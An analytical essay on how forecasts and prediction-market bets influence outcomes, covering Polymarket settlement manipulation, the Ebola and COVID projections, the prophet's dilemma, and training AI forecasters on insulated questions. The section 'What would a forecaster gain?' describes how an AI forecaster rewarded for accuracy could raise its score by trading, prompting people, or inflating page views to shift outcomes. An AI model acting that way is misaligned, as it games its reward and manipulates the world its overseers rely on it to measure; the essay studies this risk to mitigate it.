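On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a war correspondent at the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket had a contract on whether an Iranian missile would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles didn't count, and some traders argued that the explosion came from the remains of one. The contract might resolve to "no" if Fabian changed his report.

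The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) reports that strangers first politely asked Fabian to correct the article, and that a man calling himself Haim, who said he had $900,000 at stake, then threatened Fabian and his family and offered him money to change it. Bashir's *Polymarket Moves Against Users Who Allegedly Threatened Israeli Reporter* (2026) reports that bettors also forged an email exchange in which Fabian seemed to agree to a correction.

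Fabian admitted wondering, "Do I just change it? Because it doesn't really matter." He decided the demands would never stop if he gave in, so he went to the police and published the story. Polymarket banned the accounts involved and said it would pass their details to the authorities. The market was still open as of mid-March, and no arrests or charges seem to have become public since.

In this case, the event is unusually easy to separate from the measurement of it. About $200,000 was at stake at the end of March 10. Over the following days, traders bet another $7 million on how the dispute would end, when nothing could change what had landed near Beit Shemesh. The threats show that a reporter can come under pressure over a detail that hardly matters to other readers, but they failed, so they don't show that such pressure works.

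Polymarket settles disputes like this one by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token. Voters who side with the majority earn rewards and the rest lose a little of their stake, so each has a reason to vote as they expect the others to. That makes them trackers, in the first section's terms, and a widely believed forecast of the vote could be self-fulfilling even after the event is over. A few large holders can also dominate the vote. In March 2025, a $7 million market on a US-Ukraine minerals deal resolved "yes" although the countries had not yet signed one. One holder had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

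Maps can depend on even fewer people. In November 2025, the Institute for the Study of War said someone had made an unauthorised edit to its map of the fighting in Ukraine. The edit showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad and appeared around the time a Polymarket contract about the city was due to resolve. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the editor had bet on the contract.

### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

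The best statistical evidence concerns Bitcoin price contracts that Polymarket launched on February 12, 2026. Traders bet on whether Bitcoin would be at least as expensive at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. The contracts settled on a single closing price from Chainlink, which combines data from many exchanges. A trader who held "up" contracts could try to win by buying Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price up. The push did not have to be large, because Bitcoin's price typically changes by less than 0.07% in five minutes.

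Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. They compared the last ten seconds of each five-minute period with the earlier trading, then checked how this difference had changed since the summer of 2025, before the contracts existed. In the last ten seconds, net order flow (the gap between buying and selling by traders who accept the prices on offer) rose by about 50%, and price movements grew by 15%.

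About a tenth of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds. When the contract had been priced between 40 and 60 cents just before the close, about a quarter reversed. Order flow also jumped 3.9 times as much in these undecided contracts as in the rest. Both findings fit manipulation, since pushing the price is most useful when the outcome is close, and the price should recover once the pushing stops.

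Dai and colleagues then selected the tenth of contracts with the most unusual net order flow in the final ten seconds, at least 16 times its typical level earlier in the same five minutes. These 1,613 contracts were more likely than others to close overnight or at weekends, when trading is thin and the same amount of buying or selling moves the price further. The table shows how often the side that traders favoured lost. The last two columns cover a period after Polymarket changed the settlement rule.

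| Price of favoured side | Normal contracts, Feb–Apr | Push against it, Feb–Apr | Normal contracts, Aug–Oct | Push against it, Aug–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90–100 cents | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

In the first period, a side that traders considered almost certain to win lost a third of the time when a push ran against it. Manipulation may not explain all of those losses, because real news in the last ten seconds would also produce heavy trading against the favoured side and make it lose more often. Even if manipulation caused every loss above the normal rate, that would be about 280 contracts, or less than 2% of the 16,073 in the sample.

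### Hedging, luck and profit

The main innocent explanation is hedging. A professional trader who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset this risk by buying Bitcoin. This buying could push the price above the threshold even if the trader doesn't intend to manipulate it.

Dai and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. First, pushes reversed the likely outcome of many contracts in which one side was almost certain to win. A small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the value of such a contract, so there is little to hedge. Second, the professionals' positions grew steadily over the five minutes, while most of the Bitcoin trading came in one burst at the end. Third, in contracts with an upward push, the professionals were short by about 1,350 contracts on average as the last ten seconds began and could lose at most about $1,350, while net purchases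 of Bitcoin in those ten seconds averaged about $1.7 million. The third reason is the most convincing because it also rules out hedging by traders who wait until the last moment.

The evidence about who profited is weaker. Dai and colleagues label a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the affected contracts and made at least $2,000 on them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met this test. They gained $8.2 million in the affected contracts and roughly broke even in the other contracts. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the affected contracts, and professional market makers lost $0.6 million.

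The wallets were chosen for having made money, so as a group they were bound to show a profit. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they observe profits, not intentions, and that a wallet could qualify through luck or unrelated information. Breaking even in other contracts doesn't rule out luck, because traders who were merely lucky in the affected contracts would tend to do the same. The total also depends on the profit threshold. A minimum of $500 gives 2,158 wallets and $9.6 million, while a minimum of $10,000 gives 210 wallets and $5.7 million.

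These profits don't include the cost of trading Bitcoin. The 821 wallets gained about $5,100 per affected contract, or 0.3% of a $1.7 million push. If they funded the whole push themselves, buying and reselling the Bitcoin had to cost less than that for them to come out ahead. The evidence from order flow and price reversals that manipulation took place is therefore stronger than the evidence from profits about who did it or how much they made.

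### Averages and independent sources

Polymarket changed the settlement rule after Dai and colleagues published the first version of their paper on June 30 and Bloomberg reported on it. Since August 14, the five-minute contracts have settled on Bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds. A ten-second push now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much.

The pattern largely vanished after the change. The increase in final order flow fell from 30% in the eleven weeks before the change to 13%, and it was no longer concentrated in undecided contracts. As the table shows, pushes against the favoured side no longer won more often than normal. Some order flow moved to earlier in the 60 seconds, but Dai and colleagues found little evidence that manipulators had adapted by spreading out their trades.

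They also followed 921 wallets that met their test for manipulators in the weeks before the change. These wallets made $7.4 million in affected contracts before the change and only $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. Again, luck would produce a similar drop, because lucky traders don't usually stay lucky. A stronger test would identify wallets in one period under the old rule and follow them into a later period under the same rule.

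A longer horizon may help too. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts used the same price source but raised final order flow by only about 7%, with no reversal afterwards. This fits the threshold calculation for share prices, in which a push of a given size matters less over a longer period. But the estimate comes from the four months before the five-minute contracts launched, when traders may not yet have discovered the tactic.

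The Paris contracts were vulnerable partly because they settled on the day's highest temperature. A 4°C rise lasting twelve minutes can set that high, but it adds only about 0.03°C to the day's average (4 × 12 / 1,440).

Using several sensors would also have helped. Suppose three sensors record highs of 18.0°C, 18.2°C and 18.4°C, and someone heats the first to 23°C. The average rises by almost 1.7°C, but the median, or middle value, rises only from 18.2°C to 18.4°C. To move the median much further, the person would have to tamper with a second sensor. Switching to Le Bourget replaced one sensor with another, so tampering with one sensor could still decide the result.

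Using several sources gives little protection if they all move together. Chainlink already combined prices from many exchanges, but traders quickly close any gap between them, so pushing the price on Binance soon moves prices on the others. Similarly, relying on three newspapers that repeat one reporter's account of a missile strike is no safer than relying on the reporter alone.

### What would a forecaster gain?

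The people suspected or accused of interfering in these cases stood to win bets, and no published forecast moved a reading by itself. The Paris trader needed someone to heat a sensor, and the Bitcoin traders needed money to move a price. These cases show that people will interfere with a reading when they can profit from it, but not that a forecast would persuade anyone else to do so.

An AI forecaster rewarded for accuracy can benefit from the same changes without placing a bet. Suppose it gives Bitcoin a 90% chance of rising. Under the first section's reward, 1 − (p − y)², it receives 0.99 if the contract resolves "up" and 0.19 if it resolves "down". A last-second price move that changes the result from "down" to "up" therefore raises the forecaster's reward by 0.80. To cause such a move, the forecaster would have to trade or prompt someone else to. It has few ways to do either if it can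 only search the web and submit a probability, but many more if it can also spend money or send messages.

Even a system that only does research could slightly affect an open question about how much attention something gets, since opening a page can add to its view count. If a page normally gets 200 views a day and the model attempts the question eight times in one day, opening the page five times per attempt, it adds 40 views, or 20%. Forty extra plays would make no noticeable difference to a song with 50 million. Some sites also exclude automated visits from their counts.

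## When does a warning prevent what it predicts?

A weather service that forecasts a deadly storm hopes people will leave, even though fewer deaths will make its forecast look too high. Agencies that warn of epidemics, famines and technical failures also want people to act on their warnings. Readers of an election forecast want different results, so their responses can cancel out, but hardly anyone wants an epidemic to spread. Publishing a warning therefore usually makes the predicted harm less likely (negative exposure) if readers can do something about the danger.

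### Hazard and harm

The hazard is the dangerous event, such as a hurricane, and the harm is what it does to people. A warning can't change a hurricane's path, but it can persuade people to leave the coast. "Will the hurricane reach Florida by Friday?" is therefore an insulated question, while "Will it kill more than 50 people?" has negative exposure if people have the time and means to escape.

Researchers have measured how much weather forecasts reduce harm by studying their errors. In *Fatal Errors* (2023), Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine compared US deaths on days with similar temperatures but different forecasts. They found more deaths when the forecast had been too mild, but no fewer when it had been too extreme. They estimated that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (2024), Renato Molina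 and Ivan Rudik estimated that forecast improvements since 2007 had cut the total cost of a major US hurricane by 19%, or about $5 billion on average.

For other dangers, a warning can sometimes change the hazard too.

| Danger | Hazard | Harm | Can a warning change the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Path and wind speed | Deaths, damage | No |
| Famine | Drought | Hunger, deaths | No, but war and food prices also matter |
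| Epidemic | Spread of a virus | Illness, deaths | Yes, if people avoid infecting each other |
| Technical failure | Fault in a machine | Accident | Yes, if engineers repair it |

Epidemics are especially open to influence because each infection that people prevent also prevents the infections that would have followed from it.

### The 2014 Ebola projection

By the end of August 2014, West Africa had reported 3,685 cases of Ebola. The following month, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by January 20, 2015. They estimated that official counts included only two in five cases, and correcting for this raised the projection to 1.4 million.

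The numbers were this large because cases were doubling about every 20 days. At that rate, 8,000 cases at the end of September would become almost 390,000 in 112 days. Faster growth in Liberia accounts for most of the rest.

The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017). But the CDC projection assumed that nobody would introduce further measures or change their behaviour. In another scenario in the CDC paper, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise kept from infecting others by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by January 20. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the high projections would become very unlikely as governments delivered the help they had promised.

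The CDC later credited the projection with helping to prevent the outcome it described. Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, called it "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the response. Thomas Frieden was the CDC's director, so he was judging his own agency's work. But Chowell and colleagues, who criticise the early models for overestimating the epidemic, also think that such dire estimates probably triggered the strong international response. Even a small gain in speed could have mattered, because in the CDC's model each month of delay roughly tripled the peak number of daily cases. At that rate, starting ten days earlier would have lowered the peak by about 30%.

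The timing suggests that the projection was only partly responsible for the epidemic's decline. Meltzer and colleagues mention aid commitments that governments had already announced, so publication can't have prompted those, although officials may have seen the numbers earlier. The epidemic in Liberia's capital, Monrovia, was also about to decline. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) reports that the number of bodies collected there after suspected Ebola deaths peaked at 380 in the week of September 15 and fell to 160 by the week of October 20. In the CDC's model, incubation and illness together last about 12 days, so infections had probably peaked in early September. In Lofa County, in northern Liberia, cases started falling towards the end of August. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* attributes much of that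 fall to a treatment centre that had expanded from 10 beds to 100.

Some of the help came too late to make much difference. The 11 treatment units the US military built in Liberia treated only 28 patients in total. Stars and Stripes, citing the New York Times, reported that cases had already fallen drastically when the first unit opened.

The CDC's original model projected about 23,000 reported Ebola cases in Liberia by October 31 without further measures, but the actual number was 6,525. To estimate what would have happened without isolation, Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, fitted the model to later data and then removed all effective isolation from September 23 onwards. This gave about 15,300 cases, so they estimated that isolation had prevented about 9,100. The remaining gap of nearly 8,000 cases between the two projections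 must come from changes before September 23 or from the original model being too pessimistic.

The original model was probably too pessimistic. Chowell and colleagues explain that Ebola spreads mainly within families and other close groups, and people become more careful as they learn about it. Local outbreaks therefore tend to slow after a few rounds of infection. Even in the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth had become slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large international response. West Africa would probably never have had 1.4 million cases, even with much less help, but the projection may still have saved many lives by bringing help sooner.

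### Imperial College's COVID-19 report

On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published Report 9, which projected about 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to control the virus. It projected about 250,000 deaths even with mitigation, meaning measures that slow an epidemic without stopping it. The report recommended suppression, meaning measures strong enough that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Britain went into lockdown a week later.

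*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) argues that the report may have changed scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, had been offering ministers a range of measures, but on March 18, two days after discussing the report, it specifically recommended closing schools. A graph in the report may have contributed to this by showing that patients would need far more intensive care beds than hospitals had. The government also changed its strategy immediately after publication and adopted almost all of the recommended measures within days.

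Van Basshuysen and colleagues consider the effect on individuals more speculative. Under a rule that lets a household meet one other person at a time, someone could see a different friend every night or the same friend each time. People who have read an alarming forecast may choose to see the same friend because it is safer. Publishing a model's results could therefore make its assumption about how well distancing works wrong.

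The order of events weakens the case that the published report changed government policy. Ferguson said in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the government had fundamentally made the decision the day before publication. At a SAGE meeting on March 13, he had asked representatives of NHS England whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, and they said no. The first systematic hospital data were also arriving, another modelling group had reached very similar results, and many other European countries had already chosen suppression.

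But Ferguson's team had also influenced the decision privately. On March 14, the team prepared slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and Ferguson believes ministers saw them the next morning. Earlier projections had much less influence. On March 10, Ferguson felt that officials were treating them as unlikely to come true, and asked whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. Officials apparently did not believe the projections until hospital data and the NHS's answer supported them.

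If the report or the slides brought the lockdown forward by even a day, the effect could have been large. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1, 2020, or 48% of deaths in the first wave. If each earlier day reduced deaths by the same proportion, starting one day earlier would have reduced them by about 9%, or roughly 4,000.

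These figures are disputed. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Ferguson's own team did the modelling, and that the critics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculation as fact. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a review which found that lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by only about 3% on average. Comparisons between countries can underestimate the effect, because governments were more likely to impose strict lockdowns when outbreaks were bad. But many people had started to stay at home before governments told them to, and modellers overestimate the effect if they attribute this change to lockdown. It is therefore very uncertain how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved, and even more uncertain how many Report 9 saved.

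### Somalia's ignored warnings

From late 2010, monitoring groups funded by the United States and the United Nations warned repeatedly that drought was creating a food crisis in Somalia. Aid rose sharply only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. Some donors had held back partly because they feared that al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled the worst-affected areas, would take the aid, or that supporting work there would break anti-terrorism laws. Researchers later estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people.

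The donors had read the warnings and had months to act, but the forecasts had little influence on what they did. A more accurate AI forecast would probably not have changed this, because it would not have made aid easier to deliver or removed the legal risk.

In 2017, after similar warnings, donors responded much earlier and the UN did not declare a famine. Even so, researchers estimated that about 45,000 more people died than normal. The earlier response probably saved many lives, but the two crises also differed in other ways, including food prices and how easily aid workers could reach people.

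### When success looks like a false alarm

In the 1990s, many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and programmers warned that computers would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. We would expect this outcome if the repairs worked, but also if the danger had been small all along.

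When people prepare for a threat and no disaster follows, we learn little about whether the threat was real. Suppose there was a 50% chance that it was real, a real threat would certainly have caused a disaster without preparation, and preparation prevents 90% of such disasters. After people prepare and no disaster follows, the chance that the threat was real falls only to 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%. If nobody had prepared, the absence of a disaster would have shown that there was no threat.

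Comparing places that prepared more with places that prepared less can help show whether preparation prevented the harm. Italy and South Korea reportedly spent much less on the year 2000 problem than the United States or Britain and also had few failures. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but Italy and South Korea also used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. Comparisons between countries have the same problem in epidemics, because a country that does nothing can benefit when its neighbours control a virus.

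Timing can also help show whether a warning led to a decline. If cases start to fall before anyone acts on the warning, something else must have started the decline, which is why the September peak in Monrovia is useful evidence about the Ebola projection. Timing is less clear evidence when several measures begin within a few weeks of each other. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* concludes that no single factor explains the country's success, and lists government leadership, international help and communities' own efforts among the causes.

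A third approach is to compare the outcome with a scenario that forecasters published in advance. The CDC had projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by January 21, 2015 if countries acted urgently. Frieden and Damon compared this with the 8,500 to 24,000 that occurred. The match is good evidence that the model could describe an epidemic under control. It doesn't show that the no-action scenario was right, or that the projection caused the action. Frieden and Damon also inferred from the match that isolation had increased about as fast as the model assumed, but that inference is weaker evidence than a count of isolated patients.

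People who mistake a successful warning for a false alarm can become less likely to believe the next one. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that scepticism about Imperial's projections may have contributed to the British government's refusal to impose the short lockdown its scientific advisers were calling for in autumn 2020.

### The prophet's dilemma

Some warnings can't be both public and correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example. Officials introduce social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it.

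This is known as the prophet's dilemma. Because the response function jumps, as with the extra trains in the first section, no published probability is correct. The true probability is 100% after any forecast up to 50% and zero after any higher forecast.

The jump would disappear if officials were less predictable. Suppose their chance of acting rises steadily from 0% at a forecast of 40% to 100% at a forecast of 60%. A forecast of 50% is then correct, because officials act half the time. But a small change makes the forecast much less accurate. If the forecaster publishes 52% instead, officials act 60% of the time and the true probability falls to 40%.

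The correct forecast of 50% is also less useful than a forecast of 60%. At 50%, half of the outbreaks still happen, while a forecast of 60% would prevent all of them and so be wrong every time. An agency that cares about public health should prefer the 60% forecast, although people might stop believing its forecasts after enough apparent false alarms.

Officials can act on a forecast without making it wrong if it predicts the hazard instead of the harm. In July 2020, the UN released about $5.2 million to help people in Bangladesh before a flood peaked. The first trigger in its plan was a forecast of a more than 50% chance that the river's flow would reach a level expected only once in five years. The money could reduce hunger but couldn't affect the river. This approach works less well for epidemics, because the measures that protect people also change how the virus spreads.

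### Forecasting each choice separately

Boeken and colleagues propose giving a separate forecast for each choice officials could make. In their example, the forecaster publishes a 100% chance of an outbreak if officials do nothing and a 0% chance if they introduce distancing. Officials choose distancing, no outbreak follows, and the forecast for that choice is correct.

The same method works with less extreme numbers. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is 80% if schools stay open and 10% if they close. If officials read both numbers and close the schools, the chance is 10%, as published. An AI system asked only "Will there be a large outbreak by March?" would have to combine the two numbers into one, using its estimate of how likely officials are to close the schools. If officials then acted on its answer, the system would face the prophet's dilemma.

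This remedy works only if the forecast affects the outbreak solely through the officials' decision, and if nothing else influences both the decision and the outbreak. To see why the second condition matters, suppose that without action, severe outbreaks spread widely 90% of the time and mild ones 20% of the time. Officials can see which outbreaks are severe and act only against those, which cuts their risk of spreading widely to 40%. In past records, outbreaks then spread widely 40% of the time when officials acted and 20% when they didn't. Someone who used these numbers as forecasts would conclude that acting doubles the risk, when it actually cuts the risk in severe outbreaks by more than half.

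Another limit is that we observe only the outcome of the choice officials make. If they close the schools, nobody finds out whether the 80% forecast for keeping them open was right. The true figure might have been 30%, and officials could keep closing schools for years without discovering the mistake. Boeken and colleagues also prove that the usual scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts in this setting, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

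The public may also react to the forecast. If parents read that there is an 80% chance of an outbreak if schools stay open, many may keep their children at home, and the true chance might fall to 50% even though officials do nothing. Forecasting only a week or two ahead partly solves this, because many of the people who will fall ill in that time are already infected and new precautions can't change the numbers much. But it also gives officials much less warning.

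Another solution is to add the public's behaviour to the forecast's conditions, as the CDC did when it assumed that neither governments nor communities in West Africa would do anything more about Ebola. That situation never arose, so the final case count couldn't show whether the forecast of 1.4 million cases was right.

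## Which questions are largely out of a forecast's reach?

Some questions need none of these remedies, because publishing a forecast could hardly change their outcomes. A question is insulated if it passes any one of three tests, provided that nobody can easily interfere with the measurement that settles it:

- The events that determine the answer happened before the forecast appeared.
- Nobody who reads the forecast can affect the outcome.
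- The outcome adds up so many people's actions that the readers' share is negligible.

A forecast has little or no influence if lead time, elasticity or reach is at or near zero, because the rough rule in the second section multiplies the three. Readers have no lead time if the events are already over. Elasticity is zero if readers can't affect the outcome, and reach is close to zero if they are a tiny share of the people involved.

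A forecast can influence an outcome even when many people are involved. Next year's inflation depends on millions of shoppers and companies, but a central bank's forecast could still be self-fulfilling if most of them believe it. Births are a safer example of an outcome that is largely out of reach. Suppose the question is whether a country will record more than 600,000 births next year, estimates are typically off by 10,000, and a forecast leads 50 couples to have a child. By the normal-curve formula used earlier for share prices, the chance of passing the threshold rises by at most 0.2 percentage points (0.4 × 50 / 10,000). To raise it by ten points, the forecast would have to lead at least 2,500 couples to have a child.

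### Insulated questions and their loopholes

| Question | Why readers can hardly change it | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Will a strong earthquake strike a region this month? | They can't affect the fault | Seismologists revise the magnitude |
| Will an eclipse begin at the predicted minute? | They can't affect the Moon | Practically none |
| Will a region have a wet month? | They can't affect the weather | The answer depends on one rain gauge |
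| Was last month's inflation above 3%? | The month is over | A leak or a revision |
| Did a finished but unpublished trial find a benefit? | The data already exist | A researcher chooses the analysis or the publication date |
| Who will win a match? | Many players take part, and both teams already want to win | Match-fixing, or a bet on one player's actions |
| Will life expectancy rise this year? | It depends on millions of people | Statisticians change the method |

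People have some control even over earthquakes. Oil companies in Oklahoma have triggered some by injecting wastewater underground, so a regulator there who believed an alarming forecast could order them to stop.

Official statistics are often fixed weeks before anyone publishes them. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question about whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. AI systems had to forecast the answer as of July 1, 2026. The second quarter had ended the day before, but the Office for National Statistics did not release its estimate until August 13. Later revisions can't change the answer because the question is about the first estimate. A leak can't change it either, but an AI system that saw the leaked figure would look more skilled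 than it was.

A forecast has more room to influence the reported result of an unpublished experiment, because the researcher may still be able to choose how to analyze the data. Suppose a drug has no effect, but any one analysis of the trial data has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. A researcher who tries five independent analyses has a 23% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit (1 − 0.95⁵). A published 90% forecast of success might encourage her to keep trying. If she has to register her analysis before the data arrive, she has much less freedom to try others.

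Researchers and journals also influence when a result appears. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about whether researchers would show by December 2025 that certain compounds strengthen opioid pain relief in mice without worsening side effects on breathing and the heart. The result came out that month, so a delay of a few weeks could have changed the answer.

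### One pitch and a whole game

Athletes can read the odds on their own matches and affect the result, but a forecast can usually do little to change how hard they try. Smaller events within a match, which people also bet on, can be much easier to influence.

On December 7, 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted Emmanuel Clase, a relief pitcher for baseball's Cleveland Guardians, of rigging pitches so sports bettors could profit, according to ABC News' *Cleveland Guardians pitcher Emmanuel Clase found guilty of rigging pitches* (2026). The Associated Press' *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026) reports that the case largely concerned 20 pitches from 2023 to 2025, 18 of them Clase's. The jury found his teammate Luis Ortiz guilty only of money laundering.

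According to the indictment, summarised in *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2025), bettors agreed with Clase on the type or speed of a pitch, sometimes during the game, and bet on it. Prosecutors said he often threw these pitches into the dirt to make sure that umpires called them balls and not strikes, and that the bettors won at least $400,000 on his pitches.

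A professional pitcher can deliberately throw a ball instead of a strike almost every time, but a game has around 300 pitches, and one extra ball typically changes his team's chance of winning by perhaps a percentage point. Major League Baseball made a similar distinction when it and its betting partners capped bets on single pitches at $200. MLB (2025) explained that most bets on details of a game depend on several players, but one player can determine a pitch, and that pitch may not affect the result.

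Other bets fall in between. Newsday lists bets on minutes played, yards gained and points scored among those that one player can affect. A basketball player can guarantee scoring fewer than 20 points by leaving the game early, but can't guarantee scoring more.

Clase's case shows that outcome elasticity can be very high for a single pitch. But because he was working with bettors, not reacting to a published probability, it doesn't show that a forecast alone would have changed a pitch.

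### How rewording changes exposure

A question's author can often close a loophole by changing the wording.

| More exposed | Less exposed |
|---|---|
| Will the highest reading at one airport pass 30°C on Saturday? | Will Saturday's highs, averaged over twenty stations, pass 30°C? |
| Will the trial's authors report a significant benefit? | Will the analysis they registered in advance show a significant benefit? |
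| Will this finance minister leave office this year? | Will more than five of these twenty finance ministers leave office this year? |

If someone heats one sensor by 4°C, as apparently happened in Paris, the average over twenty stations rises by only 0.2°C. In the question about the trial, the authors can no longer pick the best of five analyses.

Suppose each of the 20 ministers has a 25% chance of leaving, and a forecast raises one minister's chance by ten points. That minister's departure changes whether more than five leave only if exactly five of the other 19 leave, which has about a 20% chance. The chance that more than five leave therefore rises by only two points.

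Rewording a question may make it less useful. For example, an investor who needs to know whether one country will replace its finance minister learns little from a forecast about twenty countries.

### Insulated questions as a comparison group

Insulated questions can also help researchers check whether a forecaster is influencing outcomes. Suppose a forecaster publishes some of its forecasts and keeps others private. If the published forecasts score better than the private ones on exposed questions but not on insulated ones, influence is one possible explanation. The Brier scores in this table are invented.

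| Questions | Unpublished | Published | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Insulated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Influence can't explain the improvement of 0.01 on insulated questions. Perhaps the forecaster takes more care over forecasts that people will read. If this care helps equally on exposed questions, an improvement of 0.03 on those questions remains unexplained.

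Epidemiologists use the same idea, which they call a negative control. In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues found that older people vaccinated against flu were less likely to die than unvaccinated ones even before the flu season began. The vaccine couldn't yet have been protecting them from flu, so they must have been healthier to begin with.

The remaining 0.03 could have several other causes. The forecaster may have published its forecasts on the easiest political questions, or made the published ones later, with more information. Readers may have sent it useful evidence, which they are more likely to have about politics than about earthquakes.

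Differences in how often events happen can also mislead. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with a forecaster who knows only how often events happen in each category. If 10% of the events in the published questions happen and 30% of those in the unpublished ones, this forecaster scores 0.09 on the first group and 0.21 on the second. That gap of 0.12 is four times as large as the one to explain, and it arises without any influence or skill.

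The difference could also be luck. If scores typically vary by about 0.2 from one question to the next, each of the four groups needs about 700 questions for a difference of 0.03 to be twice its standard error.

In a better experiment, researchers would collect all the forecasts first and then publish a random half. The forecaster could not choose which forecasts to publish, take more care over those, or revise them after hearing from readers. No study of an AI forecaster seems to have done this.

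Even this experiment could fail to detect a forecast's influence. Suppose the true probability of an event is 50% and exposure is 0.2. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the true probability rises to 56%, and the expected Brier score improves from 0.34 to about 0.30. But if the forecaster publishes an accurate 50%, the expected score is 0.25 whether or not anyone reads the forecast. So the comparison detects influence mainly when forecasts would otherwise have been wrong. Self-defeating forecasts also make published scores worse, which could offset the improvement from self-fulfilling ones in the average.

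### Does skill learned on insulated questions carry over?

A developer worried about influencing outcomes could train a forecaster only on questions whose outcomes its forecasts would barely affect. There are many such questions, because weather stations and statistical agencies constantly publish new figures. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, propose using public data such as economic indicators for large-scale training. They also point out that presidential elections are rare and that lessons from one may not apply to the next.

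However, the model may become worse at politics and economics than one trained on a mixture. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes one question on whether a certain official report would show US consumer prices rising at least 4.0% over a year, and another on whether the Trump administration would announce by a deadline that it would end or suspend its 50% tariffs on India. Past price data help with the inflation question but contain little about how a president decides on tariffs.

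No study seems to have trained a model only on insulated questions and tested it on political ones. The closest evidence comes from models tested on questions that differed from their training questions in source, format or academic field.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,028 events from Polymarket. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on new Polymarket questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, a separate set of forecasting questions. (These scores add up the errors over all possible answers, so they can be as high as 2.) The improvement therefore carried over to another source, but both sets cover many kinds of events, so this doesn't show that skill at forecasting rainfall would carry over to elections.

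Training on news questions gave a less encouraging result. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to forecast also became better at judging how sure to be of their answers on tests of general knowledge and science. But training only on questions with open-ended answers did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. When Ye and colleagues tried their method, scores improved on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Polymarket questions, though that difference could be due to chance. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to search less. It made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 before training. A model trained mainly on temperatures might likewise learn to check one weather forecast and stop searching.

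Corrections for overconfidence don't always carry over to new kinds of questions either. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tested several on 3,208 Kalshi questions. The standard corrections, which were fitted to questions from other sources, made the probabilities less reliable, while the paper's own method still improved them.

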